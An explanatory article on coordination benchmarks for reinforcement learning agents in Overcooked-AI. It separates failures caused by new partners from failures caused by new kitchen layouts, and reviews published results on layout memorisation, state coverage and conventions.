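# Separating Partner Generalization from Environment Generalization in Coordination Benchmarks

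## Why a low coordination score has two possible causes

A coordination benchmark measures how well an artificial agent works with another player on a shared task. The score is the reward the two players earn together. The agent is usually a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes, trained by reinforcement learning over millions of steps in a simulated game. Researchers build these benchmarks because a useful assistant will have to work with people and programs it never encountered in training.

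Suppose one of these agents plays a cooking game with a copy of itself in the kitchen where it trained, and the pair serves eight soups for 160 points. When the agent plays with a stranger in a different kitchen, the pair serves none and scores 0. The stranger may have divided the work in a way that never came up in training, or the agent may have learned a fixed route to the onions, which are now somewhere else. The agent might also have coped with either change alone but not with both together. The two scores are equally consistent with all three explanations, so a developer who has only those scores can't tell what to fix.

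### Overcooked-AI and its five layouts

Much of the evidence on this problem comes from Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built it for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) because they found no existing environment designed to make coordination hard. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each soup earns the team 20 points. Each timestep, a cook takes one of six actions: up, down, left, right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. The onion and dish dispensers never run out. In the original experiments, an episode lasted 400 timesteps.

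Only one of the game's five standard layouts, Forced Coordination, requires the cooks to cooperate. A barrier separates the onions and dishes from the pots and serving point, so every soup depends on one cook passing items to the other. Asymmetric Advantages also keeps the cooks apart, but *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that each cook can make and serve soup alone in their own half. Both can reach the two pots in the middle. One cook has the serving point close to the pots and the onions far away, and the other has the reverse, so specialising saves walking.

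In the other three kitchens, either cook can walk to everything. Cramped Room has so little floor that the cooks collide constantly. Coordination Ring is a loop with onions, dishes and the serving point in one corner and pots in the opposite corner. The cooks get in each other's way unless they move around the loop in compatible directions. Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central table. One cook can carry onions around the table alone, but a good pair hands them across it.

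Being able to cook alone is different from scoring well alone. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) counts Asymmetric Advantages among the layouts where a high score requires collaboration, and this is compatible with what Wang and colleagues say about it, since a solo cook there gets soups out but wastes steps. Carroll and colleagues give a rough idea of what one person can manage. When they cleaned their recordings of human play, they discarded games that fell below about what a single player could earn, and the cut-off ran from 150 points in Coordination Ring to 280 in Asymmetric Advantages, over games of about 1,200 timesteps. (They also list a cut-off of 160 for Forced Coordination, where nobody can serve a soup alone, so these figures are loose.)

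All five layouts stock only onions and allow a single recipe. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) notes that the only uncertainty about the partner is therefore where they will go, since there is only one dish they could be making.

The five kitchens are still the default after seven years. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) evaluate on all of them in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* and call them a "widely adopted benchmark". Even *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), which is about varying the environment as well as the partner, reports cross-play results separately for each of the original five.

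### Scores and the usual protocol

Some notation makes the ambiguity exact. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, describe the task as a two-player cooperative Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions open to both players, a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and both actions, a reward function whose payout the players share, and a horizon H, the length of an episode. The environment m determines the state in which play begins. Walls, pots and dispensers belong to the state, so this is enough to specify a layout. (A new recipe or a new rule takes more, because the transition or reward function then depends on m as well.)

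Call the trained agent under test the ego agent. Its score with a given partner in environment m is the expected total reward:

S(ego, partner; m) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, aᵖₜ) ], with t running from 0 to H

Here sₜ is the state at timestep t, aₜ is the ego agent's action and aᵖₜ is the partner's. The expectation averages over random starting states and the randomness in both players' choices.

The self-play score is S(ego, ego; m), the return when the agent plays with its own copy, and training by self-play pushes this number up. The cross-play score is S(egoᵢ, egoⱼ; m), where i and j are two separately trained agents. Usually the same algorithm produced both from different random seeds, and researchers average the score over many pairs. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, measured both scores for ten agents per layout, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement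 learning algorithm):

| Layout | Can one cook serve a soup alone? | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | yes | 259 | 257 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | yes | 278 | 278 | 0 |
| Coordination Ring | yes | 214 | 96 | 118 |
| Forced Coordination | no | 199 | 138 | 61 |
| Counter Circuit | yes | 163 | 59 | 104 |

Whether a layout forces cooperation is a poor predictor of the gap. The largest losses are in the two ring kitchens, where either cook could in principle do everything. Gessler and colleagues attribute the near-absence of a gap in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages to the small number of high-scoring strategies there, which leads separately trained agents to play similarly. Scores also vary widely between pairings. In Counter Circuit, the cross-play mean of 59 has a standard deviation of 57, and most pairings did badly or failed outright.

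Cross-play is the usual measure of zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner never met in training, without any practice together. In the strict sense, used by Jha and colleagues and by Gessler and colleagues, the partner is trained with the same algorithm as the ego agent. Ad hoc teamwork drops that condition, so the partner may be a policy from another algorithm, a hand-written script or a person. Both are scored by averaging S(ego, partner; m) over a set of partners, and only the set differs. Usage is looser in practice (Wang and colleagues apply "zero-shot coordination" to unseen partners in general), and the choice of partners can affect the result. Jha and colleagues warn that agents trained with one algorithm might all learn the same habit, whatever their seed, such as always walking clockwise. The agents' cross-play scores would then be high, even though none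 of them could cope with a partner who walks the other way.

None of these definitions involves changing m, and neither does the usual protocol. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each layout and tested it on that same layout, first with a "human proxy", a network that imitates recorded human play, and then with 60 real people. Ahmad and colleagues follow the same pattern with more partners. Their agent trains with a pool of 16 and is then tested with a separate pool of 16, an imitation of human play and, in a smaller comparison, 19 people. All these tests measure S(ego, new partner; m), where m is the kitchen from training. The positions of the walls, pots and dispensers stay the same, as do the recipe, cooking time and reward. Both groups vary only which cook starts in which position.

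Holding m fixed rules out an unfamiliar layout as the cause of a drop from S(ego, ego; m) to S(ego, new partner; m). Part of the drop may still come from the partner, since a slow or clumsy partner lowers the best score that any teammate could reach. Carroll and colleagues allowed for this by training another agent directly with the human proxy, as a "gold standard". Even that agent scored lower with the proxy than self-play agents scored with their own copies.

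However, the protocol does not measure S(ego, partner; m′) in a second kitchen m′. An agent that has learned to cook in general may score the same as one that has learned only this kitchen. Carroll and colleagues wanted to try training a single agent for arbitrary layouts, which they thought might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. The limit matters in practice, since Jha and colleagues later found that agents trained on a single layout scored zero with new partners in 100 new kitchens.

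Changing both things at once brings back the opening case. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, run two test tracks on a newer version of the game. "Teammate Generalization" uses new partners in familiar layouts. "Layout Generalization", despite its name, uses new partners in new layouts, and neither track puts a familiar partner in a new layout. A low score on the layout track therefore leaves open how much of the trouble came from the layout. The arithmetic shows what is missing:

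S(ego, ego; m) − S(ego, stranger; m′) = [S(ego, ego; m) − S(ego, stranger; m)] + [S(ego, stranger; m) − S(ego, stranger; m′)]

The first bracket is the loss from changing the partner, and the second is the loss from then changing the kitchen. In the opening case the left side is 160 − 0 = 160, but the split depends on the middle score, S(ego, stranger; m), which nobody measured. If it was 150, nearly all the loss came from changing the kitchen, and if it was 10, nearly all of it came from changing the partner. Changing the kitchen first and the partner second may give a different split, so a full test measures all four combinations of partner and kitchen.

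### The partner as part of the environment

So far the partner and the environment have looked like separate inputs to the score. From the ego agent's side the line between them is much harder to draw. Let πᵖ(aᵖ | s) be the probability that a fixed partner takes action aᵖ in state s. The ego agent takes action a, the partner takes aᵖ, and the game moves to a new state s′. Averaging over what the partner might do gives the transition probabilities that the ego agent actually faces:

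P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, aᵖ) · πᵖ(aᵖ | s), summing over the partner's actions aᵖ

The partner's action no longer appears on the left side of the equation. This leaves an ordinary single-agent problem, in a kitchen where onions sometimes land in the pot without the agent doing anything. Jing and colleagues state the partner's role in this form, and Carroll and colleagues used the idea as a training method. They treated the choices of their imitation of a human player as part of the environment's dynamics and trained the ego agent as if it were alone. Ahmad and colleagues average again, over a population of partners.

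Changing the partner can have the same effect on an ego agent as changing the environment. For example, a pot holds two onions, and the partner stands beside it with a third. While the ego agent waits, partner A drops the onion in on the next step with probability 0.9 and partner B with probability 0.1, so the pot fills with those same probabilities. If partner A stays but the kitchen changes so that the pot accepts an onion with probability only 1/9, the pot fills with probability 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. For this transition, the new rule has the same effect as switching to partner B. Similarly, a partner who stands still in a narrow passage blocks it just as a wall would.

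The equivalence requires a partner whose policy stays fixed, a condition that Jing and colleagues impose on purpose, and the simple form above also requires the partner to react only to the current state. People meet neither condition. Carroll and colleagues observed human players working out during an episode which way the agent kept walking and then staying out of its way, so the probabilities on the left changed as the game went on. The layout also affects the partner's half of the formula, because the partner has to act in the new states that a new kitchen produces, and a partner who was competent in the old kitchen may be useless in the new one.

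The two causes are still worth separating, partly because they suggest different remedies. Developers commonly prepare an agent for new partners by training it with many partners. Fictitious co-play, for instance, uses a population of self-play agents saved at different stages of their learning. This raises the average of S(ego, partner; m) over partners for a fixed m, and a new task requires a new population. Jha and colleagues instead prepare an agent for new kitchens by training it only with a copy of itself, on layouts generated by a randomised program. This raises the average of S(ego, ego; m) over m. They report that it also helped with new partners, so the two remedies may overlap. But a developer who knows only that the score is low has no basis for choosing between them.

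The ego agent also gets different information about a new layout than about a new partner. In the standard game, it can see the whole kitchen from the first timestep, so in principle it has what it needs to plan a route through a new layout. But it can only infer the partner's policy from the partner's actions, which takes up part of the episode.

Outside the laboratory, the partner and the environment often change separately. A household robot may have to work with a visitor in its familiar kitchen, or with its usual family in a new one. If it scores low on a test with both a new partner and a new kitchen, the family can't tell from the score which of these situations to worry about.

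## Testing whether an agent has memorised its layout

A tester can check whether an agent has memorised its kitchen layout by moving the onions, pots and serving point and seeing whether the agent still delivers soups. If it doesn't, the cause is probably fixed-layout overfitting, which means that the agent learned action sequences that work only on its training layout. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024) gives a reason to expect this. Reinforcement learning agents can memorise thousands of levels in other benchmarks, and the usual Overcooked protocol trains an agent on only one layout.

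### The test and its control

The new kitchen should differ from the training kitchen only in its layout. The recipe, cooking time, reward for a soup, available actions and observation format should all stay the same. If the tester also replaced the onions with tomatoes, the agent might score zero only because it had never learned to use tomatoes.

An agent may also score zero on a new layout because the layout is unplayable. A randomly arranged kitchen, for example, may have its only pot where no player can reach it. The tester therefore runs a control agent that has trained on many other layouts but not on the new ones. If the control serves soups on the layouts where the tested agent serves none, those layouts are playable. If both score zero, the tester can't conclude anything about either agent.

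The control should otherwise resemble the tested agent, above all in its network and training time. *InfiniteKitchen*, an abstract on training across generated kitchens, reports that graph neural networks, which represent a scene as items and the links between them, gave the best results across many layouts. A control with such a network might handle new kitchens better than an agent without one, regardless of what either had trained on.

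### Training across layouts

Jha and colleagues ran this kind of test on Overcooked, with their own training method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), as the control. In CEC, an agent trains only with a copy of itself while a program keeps generating new layouts. For each layout, the program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the objects and cooks at random, and rotates the grid 90 degrees half the time. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ layouts. Even if the kitchen changed at each of the 3 billion steps in a training run, the agent would see fewer than one in 38 million possible layouts, so remembering individual kitchens would help it little.

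The comparison covers three methods that train in a single kitchen:

- IPPO (independent PPO) is plain self-play, in which each player updates its own policy with PPO.
- FCP (fictitious co-play, described earlier) trains the agent with a population of partners.
- E3T (efficient end-to-end training) is self-play with random actions mixed into the partner's behaviour, plus an extra network that learns to predict what the partner will do.

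Jha and colleagues regarded E3T as the best existing method for coordinating with new partners in a familiar Overcooked layout. They trained six seeds of each baseline for each of the five standard layouts, and six seeds of CEC.

Every agent trained for 3 billion steps, whereas researchers often give CEC much more training than its rivals. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed each method's official implementation, training CEC for 3 billion steps and most of the others for 30 million. In a test for memorisation, this hundredfold difference would be a second possible reason for the control's success. Kang and colleagues also left CEC out of one comparison, objecting that it needs access to the environment in order to change it. The objection has less force here, since anyone testing for memorisation has to build new layouts anyway.

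### A game with two green squares

Before testing the methods in Overcooked, Jha and colleagues tried them on a much smaller game, Dual Destination. Two players, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a 5×5 grid without walls. Two green squares lie at equal distances from both players. The players lose 1 point each timestep and gain 3 points when they stand on different green squares. They can see the whole grid, and at each step they move one cell or stay put.

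The fixed version has two equally good solutions: red goes up and blue goes down, or the reverse. Self-play settles on one and stays there because neither player gains by switching alone. If red comes from a run that learned "red up, blue down" and blue comes from a run that learned the opposite, both players go up, end on the same square and earn nothing. If the two conventions are equally common, half of all pairings between separately trained agents will clash like this.

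The problem grows quickly with more players. Kang and colleagues used a similar game with four agents and four goals, which allows 24 ways to assign the goals. IPPO agents averaged 990 points with copies of themselves but only 77 with separately trained partners, while FCP scored 236 with such partners. The goal positions never changed, so all the loss came from changing partners.

FCP can resolve the clash in the two-player game because its training population can contain both conventions, so the agent can learn to go up if its partner goes down, and down if its partner goes up. But this rule only works while the goals are above and below. If a green square moves to one side, the rule sends the agent to an empty cell. An agent could therefore adapt to every new partner on the original grid without having learned that the green squares are the goals.

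CEC agents trained with random starting positions and random goals. Jha and colleagues excluded the fixed task from this training, so it was new to CEC, whereas IPPO and FCP had trained on it. They calculated that a perfect pair would take three steps to reach the goals and then collect 3 − 1 = 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps, for a total of −3 + 97 × 2 = 191 points out of a nominal 200, or 0.955. CEC agents paired with separately trained CEC agents scored 0.931 (standard error 0.013), significantly better than IPPO or FCP.

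CEC scored 0.966 on 100 newly generated arrangements. The ceiling of 0.955 doesn't apply to these arrangements, since random starts can put the players closer to the goals. IPPO and FCP again did significantly worse.

A harder variant with two added pink squares gives clearer figures for the drop. Players score by standing on opposite squares of either colour, so four arrangements succeed instead of two.

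| Method | Fixed task, new partner | New positions, new partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CEC | 0.404 | 0.446 |
| Population training | 0.251 | 0.005 |
| Self-play | 0.083 | 0.004 |

The population-trained agents lost nearly all of their performance when the squares moved. CEC performed just as well after the move, although it was a much weaker player in this game than in the two-square game.

When Jha and colleagues limited each player's view to a 3×3 window, they reported 0.74 for CEC, 0.61 for population training and 0.03 for self-play. They refer to "novel environments" when reporting this comparison, but they also describe the findings as the same as in the fully visible game, so the 0.61 probably comes from the fixed task, which was new only to CEC. If it did come from positions that were new to the population-trained agents, it would be strong evidence against the memorisation account.

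The same experiments show how a control can go wrong. CEC's network has a recurrent layer (an LSTM), which carries information from earlier timesteps. Without it, CEC could not reach a positive score on Dual Destination in 300 million steps. A tester who used that version as the control would have seen every agent fail and might have blamed the game.

### One hundred new kitchens

The Overcooked test had the same structure. Jha and colleagues evaluated every method on the five standard layouts, which the baselines had trained on but CEC had not, and on 100 generated layouts that none of the methods had trained on. They always paired each agent with a separately trained agent of the same type.

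FCP and E3T scored 0 on all 100 new layouts. Impossible layouts don't explain these zeros, because CEC agents could play the same layouts and significantly outscored every baseline (p < 0.0001). A fine-tuned variant of CEC averaged 41.73 points, about two soups at the usual 20 points each, and plain CEC scored higher.

On the five standard layouts, plain CEC averaged 130.51 in cross-play and beat IPPO, FCP and E3T, even though only those three had trained on these layouts. This result provides little evidence about memorisation, because the baselines were tested on layouts they already knew.

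*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* repeats the comparison with other baselines. Plain self-play, FCP and three other methods that vary or identify training partners, each trained on a single layout, all failed on 100 generated kitchens. CEC and an extension of it could play them. The result is good evidence that the failure isn't specific to FCP and E3T. It is weaker evidence that the failure would appear on somebody else's maps, because two of the four researchers also worked on CEC and the study used the same layout generator.

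### Did the agents memorise routes?

Jha and colleagues explain the zeros by arguing that an agent trained in one kitchen learns something like "move to the third cell from the left and interact", whereas a CEC agent has to learn that onions go in pots and soups go to the serving point. Their results support part of this explanation, but nobody has yet tracked what a single-layout agent does in a new kitchen.

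The generator chooses among five sets of walls and leaves half of the grids unrotated, so an agent trained in Cramped Room should find the same walls, in their original orientation, in about one in ten of the new layouts. In these roughly ten kitchens, only the objects and starting positions are new. FCP and E3T scored zero on every layout, including these, so rearranging the objects and starting positions was enough to make them fail, even without unfamiliar walls.

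Jha and colleagues also found some evidence by mapping where agents went in Counter Circuit, the kitchen with a long loop around a central table. One IPPO agent had settled on a clockwise route, with the upper cook doing more of the work, while another went counterclockwise, with the lower cook doing more. Each seemed to use at most one of the two pots. A CEC agent spread its visits more evenly and spent most time next to the pots, onions, dishes and serving point. Jha and colleagues point out that even coverage alone would prove little, because an agent acting at random would have it too.

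However, these maps show three agents in only one kitchen, the one where the IPPO agents trained. They show that self-play produced fixed routes, but not that the agents try to follow those routes elsewhere. If the account is right, a recording from a new layout should show the agent walking to where the onions were in the training kitchen and pressing "interact" against a bare wall. An agent whose network produces meaningless output when given an unfamiliar picture might instead shuffle about in a corner or stand still. Both agents would fail to generalise and score zero, but only the first would have memorised a route in the ordinary sense.

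A graded test would also help. The tester could move one onion dispenser by a single cell, then by two, and later move the pots. Jha and colleagues state on their project page that the population-trained strategy in Dual Destination fails when a green square shifts "by even a small amount". Given the logic of the up-and-down rule, it should fail in this way, but their experiments reshuffled players and goals together, so they did not measure the effect of a small shift alone.

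A change in input format also needs to be ruled out as an explanation for the single-layout agents' poor performance in the generated kitchens. These kitchens reach the agent as a 9×9 grid with 26 layers of information, and the program fills the spare cells with wall. If the single-layout agents had trained on smaller, unpadded grids, the new format alone might have lowered their performance. The appendix describes the padding as part of the layout generator but does not explicitly state that the single-layout agents trained with it.

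The appendix describes the same network for IPPO, FCP and CEC, in which image-processing layers feed into a fully connected layer, which normally accepts input of only one size. The IPPO and FCP agents could therefore hardly have run on 9×9 test grids unless they had also trained on 9×9 grids. For E3T, the appendix refers to the architecture in the original E3T paper, so it remains unclear whether the same applies to the E3T agents.

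Even when grids are the same size, kitchens can occupy different cells within them. An agent trained in Cramped Room has seen only wall in most of the 9×9 grid, so nothing in training has taught its network what an onion means in those cells. In a larger kitchen, the onions may be there. This is still overfitting to the layout, though it has more to do with the agent's perception than its route. A tester could check for it by training the agent in one kitchen and shifting that kitchen around inside the grid.

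### From many kitchens back to one

The fine-tuning experiment comes closest to showing that single-kitchen training causes the damage. Jha and colleagues made five copies of a trained CEC agent, one for each standard layout. They then trained each copy in its own layout for another 100 million steps of self-play, about 3 percent of the original 3 billion, with smaller updates than before.

The copies improved markedly at cross-play in their own kitchens, where they overtook plain CEC, IPPO and FCP. On the 100 new kitchens they got worse, dropping below plain CEC to 41.73 points. The agent could already cook in unfamiliar kitchens before the extra practice. That practice in one kitchen was the only change, as the network and observation format stayed the same.

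The loss was partial, which fits the idea that overfitting builds up with training but doesn't prove it, because fine-tuning for 100 million steps at a reduced learning rate is very different from training for 3 billion steps from scratch. These are also cross-play scores, so some of the drop may have come from two fine-tuned agents picking up habits that no longer matched. Their better cross-play in the kitchen they were fine-tuned on makes that less likely, but pairing each agent with its own copy in the new kitchens would have settled the question. That missing score is S(ego, ego; m′) in the notation used earlier.

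Fine-tuning an agent in the customer's kitchen makes it better there, and an evaluation in that kitchen will show only the improvement. To measure how much worse the agent gets on other layouts, a developer could test it on a few held-out ones before and after fine-tuning.

### When the partner is lost too

In the simulated test on 100 kitchens, both agents were trained with the same single-layout method. Neither knew the kitchen, so the zero scores don't measure how well an FCP agent would do there with a competent partner.

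They still count against the method. In three of the five standard wall plans, either cook can walk to everything, so about 60 of the 100 new kitchens should have allowed one capable cook to serve soup with little help, but no agent did so in any of them. A helpless partner can block a narrow passage, but is unlikely to have done so in every kitchen. It is harder to rule out that the agents had learned only half the job. An agent that always handed onions to its partner in training might find the onions in a new kitchen, hold one out, and wait for the rest of the episode.

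Jha and colleagues paired single-layout agents with CEC agents on these same layouts, as part of a tournament between all the methods. They used the results to work out which type of agent a population of players would come to favour, and found that it was CEC or its fine-tuned variant. The same pairings could measure what an FCP agent contributes beside a capable partner, if a tester also ran CEC with a partner that never moves. If CEC scored no higher with the FCP agent than with the motionless partner, the FCP agent would be contributing nothing.

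Using human partners also avoids the problem, since people can cook in a kitchen they haven't seen before. Jha and colleagues recruited 80 participants online, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. Each person played a series of 200-timestep games with different agents in random order and answered seven questions about each agent. Some of the IPPO and FCP agents had trained in the kitchen used for the game, while others, labelled IPPO⁻ and FCP⁻, had trained only in a different one.

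| Agent playing with a person | Had it trained in this kitchen? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E3T | yes | highest reward |
| Fine-tuned CEC | yes, after training on many others | less reward than E3T, more than IPPO and FCP |
| CEC | no | less reward than E3T, more than IPPO and FCP |
| IPPO, FCP | yes | less reward than either version of CEC |
| IPPO⁻, FCP⁻ | no | failed to carry their skills over, and participants found them the most frustrating |

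The comparison between IPPO and IPPO⁻, or between FCP and FCP⁻, is better controlled than any in the simulated test. Both agents in each pair use the same training method and play in the same kitchen with partners from the same group of people, but only one has trained in that kitchen. The "minus" agents' poor results therefore can't be explained by a partner who didn't know what to do there, which considerably strengthens the case that agents memorise their training layout.

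The human trials only partly address the objection. They used two kitchens and did not include E3T⁻. A person can cook alone in both kitchens, so a team may score well even if the agent does nothing useful. The human partners were also new to every agent, so the trials don't show how a single-layout agent would perform in a new kitchen with a partner it knew.

An agent can score well with new partners and still be overfitted to a fixed layout. E3T earned the most reward with new human partners in kitchens where it had trained, but it earned none in the 100 kitchens where it had not. Its lead over plain CEC in the familiar kitchens is hard to interpret, because CEC had not trained in them. But the fine-tuned CEC agents had, and they still earned less than E3T, so familiarity with the layout probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

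Participants nevertheless preferred CEC. They rated it the most adaptable, most enjoyable, and least frustrating agent to work with, and it bumped into them less often than any other agent. The answers to the seven questions were correlated (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such agreement, was about 0.87), so they probably reflect one overall impression. When Jha and colleagues compared average ratings, they reported a significant advantage over E3T only for the fine-tuned version.

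One suggested explanation is that CEC gives way to people even when their plans are poor, which makes it pleasant to play with but reduces the number of soups delivered. The collision counts fit this explanation. A direct check would compare CEC's reward with skilled and unskilled partners, since giving way to a skilled partner should reduce the reward only slightly.

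## Unfamiliar states as a hidden cause of failure with new partners

A new partner can put the ego agent in unfamiliar situations even in the kitchen where it trained, because the partner walks different routes and puts things down on different counters. Each arrangement of cooks and objects is a separate state of the game. If the ego agent never visited a state in training, it may fail there even though the two players would have divided the work in the same way.

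Suppose an agent trains with a copy of itself in Cramped Room, and the two always carry dishes straight from the dispenser to a finished soup, so the counters stay empty. A new partner then fetches a dish early and leaves it on a counter, creating a state the agent never encountered in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy using the states the agent visits, so its behaviour in this state is a by-product of what it learned in others. If it takes a useless action, the next state is probably unfamiliar too, and the agent may never return to its trained routine. The partner then has to work around a stuck agent, a situation that may be just as unfamiliar to the partner.

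Gessler and colleagues saw this when they played with the agents Carroll and colleagues had put online. When a person left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up an onion and putting it down again, even though they could still have made soup. This weakness resembles overfitting to a fixed layout, but the layout had not changed.

### Failure without a conflict of conventions

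Gessler and colleagues isolated the problem in a guessing game called the Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. Bob sees which of 2N light bulbs comes on and guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Button *a* lights bulb 2*a* for a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 for a dog. An even-numbered bulb therefore always means a cat, whichever button Alice presses, so the players don't need to agree on a convention.

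Ten pairs of agents trained by self-play did well together but failed when they swapped partners. For example, if Bob trained with an Alice who always pressed button 3, he only saw bulbs 6 and 7. An Alice who prefers button 5 lights bulb 10 or 11, and Bob hasn't learned how to respond to either. An agent that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

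*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests language models on the Cat and Dog game, whose rules don't specify what the signal means. "Light on" can stand for the cat or the dog, and either convention earns the maximum of 10 points. Players with opposite conventions misunderstand each other every time. The player who reads the signal has already seen the light both on and off, so showing him more states would not help.

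Both games produce a high self-play score and a low cross-play score. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) treats a drop in score after a change of partner as evidence that a convention existed, though not of what it was. The Button Game is a reason for some caution about that inference, because Alice's favourite button is a convention only in a loose sense and doesn't conflict with anyone else's.

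Fukushima and Puphal's method is more direct. They study Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and give each other limited hints. From the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, they calculate the exact probability that playing a card will fail. Players who fail less often than this probability predicts are probably reading something extra into the hints. The difference was 1.57 percentage points for agents trained to take past actions literally and 26.16 for people. Fukushima and Puphal acknowledge that a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce a difference. The original Overcooked has no hints, and therefore no literal reading to compare with, so testers there have to separate states from conventions in some other way.

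### Unit tests from 2021

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. They borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where it checks that a program handles one case correctly. Each of their tests put an agent into a chosen Overcooked state with a chosen partner and checked whether the agent did the sensible thing within a time limit.

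The tests were sorted by whether a different partner would change the criterion for success. If not, the test measured robustness to states. For example, when a finished soup is on a counter, the agent should deliver it whoever else is in the kitchen. In one test of robustness to partners, a stubborn cook carrying a soup insists on walking through, so the agent has to step aside. A separate group of partner tests requires memory. For example, a cook who has stopped playing looks like any other cook at a single moment, so the agent needs to remember the preceding steps to learn that it should take over the work.

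None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 percent. A hand-designed planner scored 86 percent on the state tests, 95 percent on the partner tests and 75 percent on the memory tests, so impossible tests do not explain the agents' low scores.

Knott and colleagues suspected that an agent has no reason to explore further once it has found a good strategy, so they tried "diverse starts", in which training episodes begin from states taken from games between people. On average, this improved results on both state and partner tests, but the agents' reward with 20 simulated human partners stayed the same or fell. One possible reason, which Knott and colleagues had foreseen, is that games between two people may visit different states from games between a person and an agent.

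The improvement on the partner tests suggests that the categories overlap. A partner who behaves oddly also creates odd states, so an agent can fail a partner test because it has not practiced in those states. The tests also leave out the situations in which conventions matter most. Each test needs one clearly correct response, so Knott and colleagues discarded ambiguous situations, such as when the partner is empty-handed and the agent could reasonably fetch either an onion or a dish.

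### Training from other pairs' states

Four years later, Gessler and colleagues took the idea of diverse starts further. In each of the five standard kitchens, they compared the ten ordinary self-play agents described earlier with another ten trained by a procedure they call state augmentation. It repeats the following steps ten times:

1. The agents play in every possible pairing.
2. A program saves every tenth state from these games in one shared buffer.
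3. Each agent trains with its own copy, starting every episode from a random state in the buffer.

An agent might start an episode with a dish on an unusual counter and both cooks in a part of the kitchen that its own strategy rarely takes them to. It learns to continue from there, but it never trains with a different agent. Both groups trained for the same total number of timesteps.

| Layout | Self-play, ordinary → augmented | Cross-play, ordinary → augmented | Gap, ordinary → augmented |
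| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 → 259 | 257 → 255 | 2 → 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 → 277 | 278 → 276 | 0 → 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 → 269 | 96 → 198 | 118 → 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 → 200 | 138 → 193 | 61 → 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 → 184 | 59 → 140 | 104 → 44 |

Gessler and colleagues describe the gap as nearly closed on all layouts. That is fair for Forced Coordination but generous for Coordination Ring, where 60 percent of the gap remains. Cross-play there improved more than the gap suggests, because the augmented agents also got better at playing with their own copies. Some found faster strategies that scored about 300 points. Cross-play scores doubled to 198, close to the 214 that ordinary agents scored in self-play, and no pairing failed completely.

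The OvercookedV2 paper concludes that failures in the original Overcooked come largely from poor coverage of states during training, which makes the game unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. It argues that because both cooks can see the whole kitchen, an agent that plays well from any state can see what its partner is doing and adapt, unless the two choose plans that clash immediately. The paper accepts that Overcooked has been a demanding test of ad hoc teamwork, where partners differ more in skill and strategy.

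The shared buffer weakens the evidence somewhat. The agents that filled it were also each other's test partners, so the experiment shows that an agent copes with strangers whose typical states it has practised. A partner from outside the group might still produce states that never entered the buffer. The buffer may also have pulled the agents towards similar strategies. If most of the saved states in a ring-shaped kitchen show cooks halfway through a clockwise lap, every agent will find it easier to continue clockwise. Gessler and colleagues argue that training each agent only with its copy prevents shared conventions, but common starting states could still push the agents weakly towards the same ones. A tester could check both points by adding partners whose games never went into the buffer.

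### What state coverage leaves unexplained

The remaining gaps in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit could come from conflicting conventions, states that the buffer missed, or differences in skill between partners. The size of the gap in a given kitchen also depends on details of training. Kang and colleagues trained ten seeds of plain self-play agents with the same basic algorithm as Gessler and colleagues, but found gaps of 66 points in Cramped Room and 190 in Forced Coordination, where Gessler and colleagues had found 2 and 61.

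The 71 points left in Coordination Ring do not look like an unavoidable result of the layout either. Kang and colleagues' own method, which trains the agent with its copy and with partners that have learned to avoid certain states, scored 316 points in cross-play there and 333 in self-play. But partners trained to avoid a state both follow different strategies and produce different states, so it is unclear which of these helped.

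Some evidence suggests that conventions persist even when training covers a very broad range of states. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang and colleagues examined a population of self-play agents trained across generated kitchens. In one Counter Circuit situation, the agent holds an onion and faces left, just below the right-hand pot. Some agents preferred to move left, while others preferred to move up or use the pot.

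However, different actions do not always conflict. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes two Overcooked teams that divide the work identically and differ only in the routes they walk. Swapping players between these teams does not hurt performance. The choice at the right-hand pot could be equally harmless.

Zhang and colleagues' foraging game gives stronger evidence because it measures the drop in score with new partners. Two players score only if they stand on the same one of two goals. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions handled new positions well but scored less with partners they had not trained with. Choosing between two goals is a real coordination problem, but unfamiliar states may still account for part of the drop. An agent and its copy would seldom wait on different goals, so neither learns how to resolve that situation.

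### OvercookedV2

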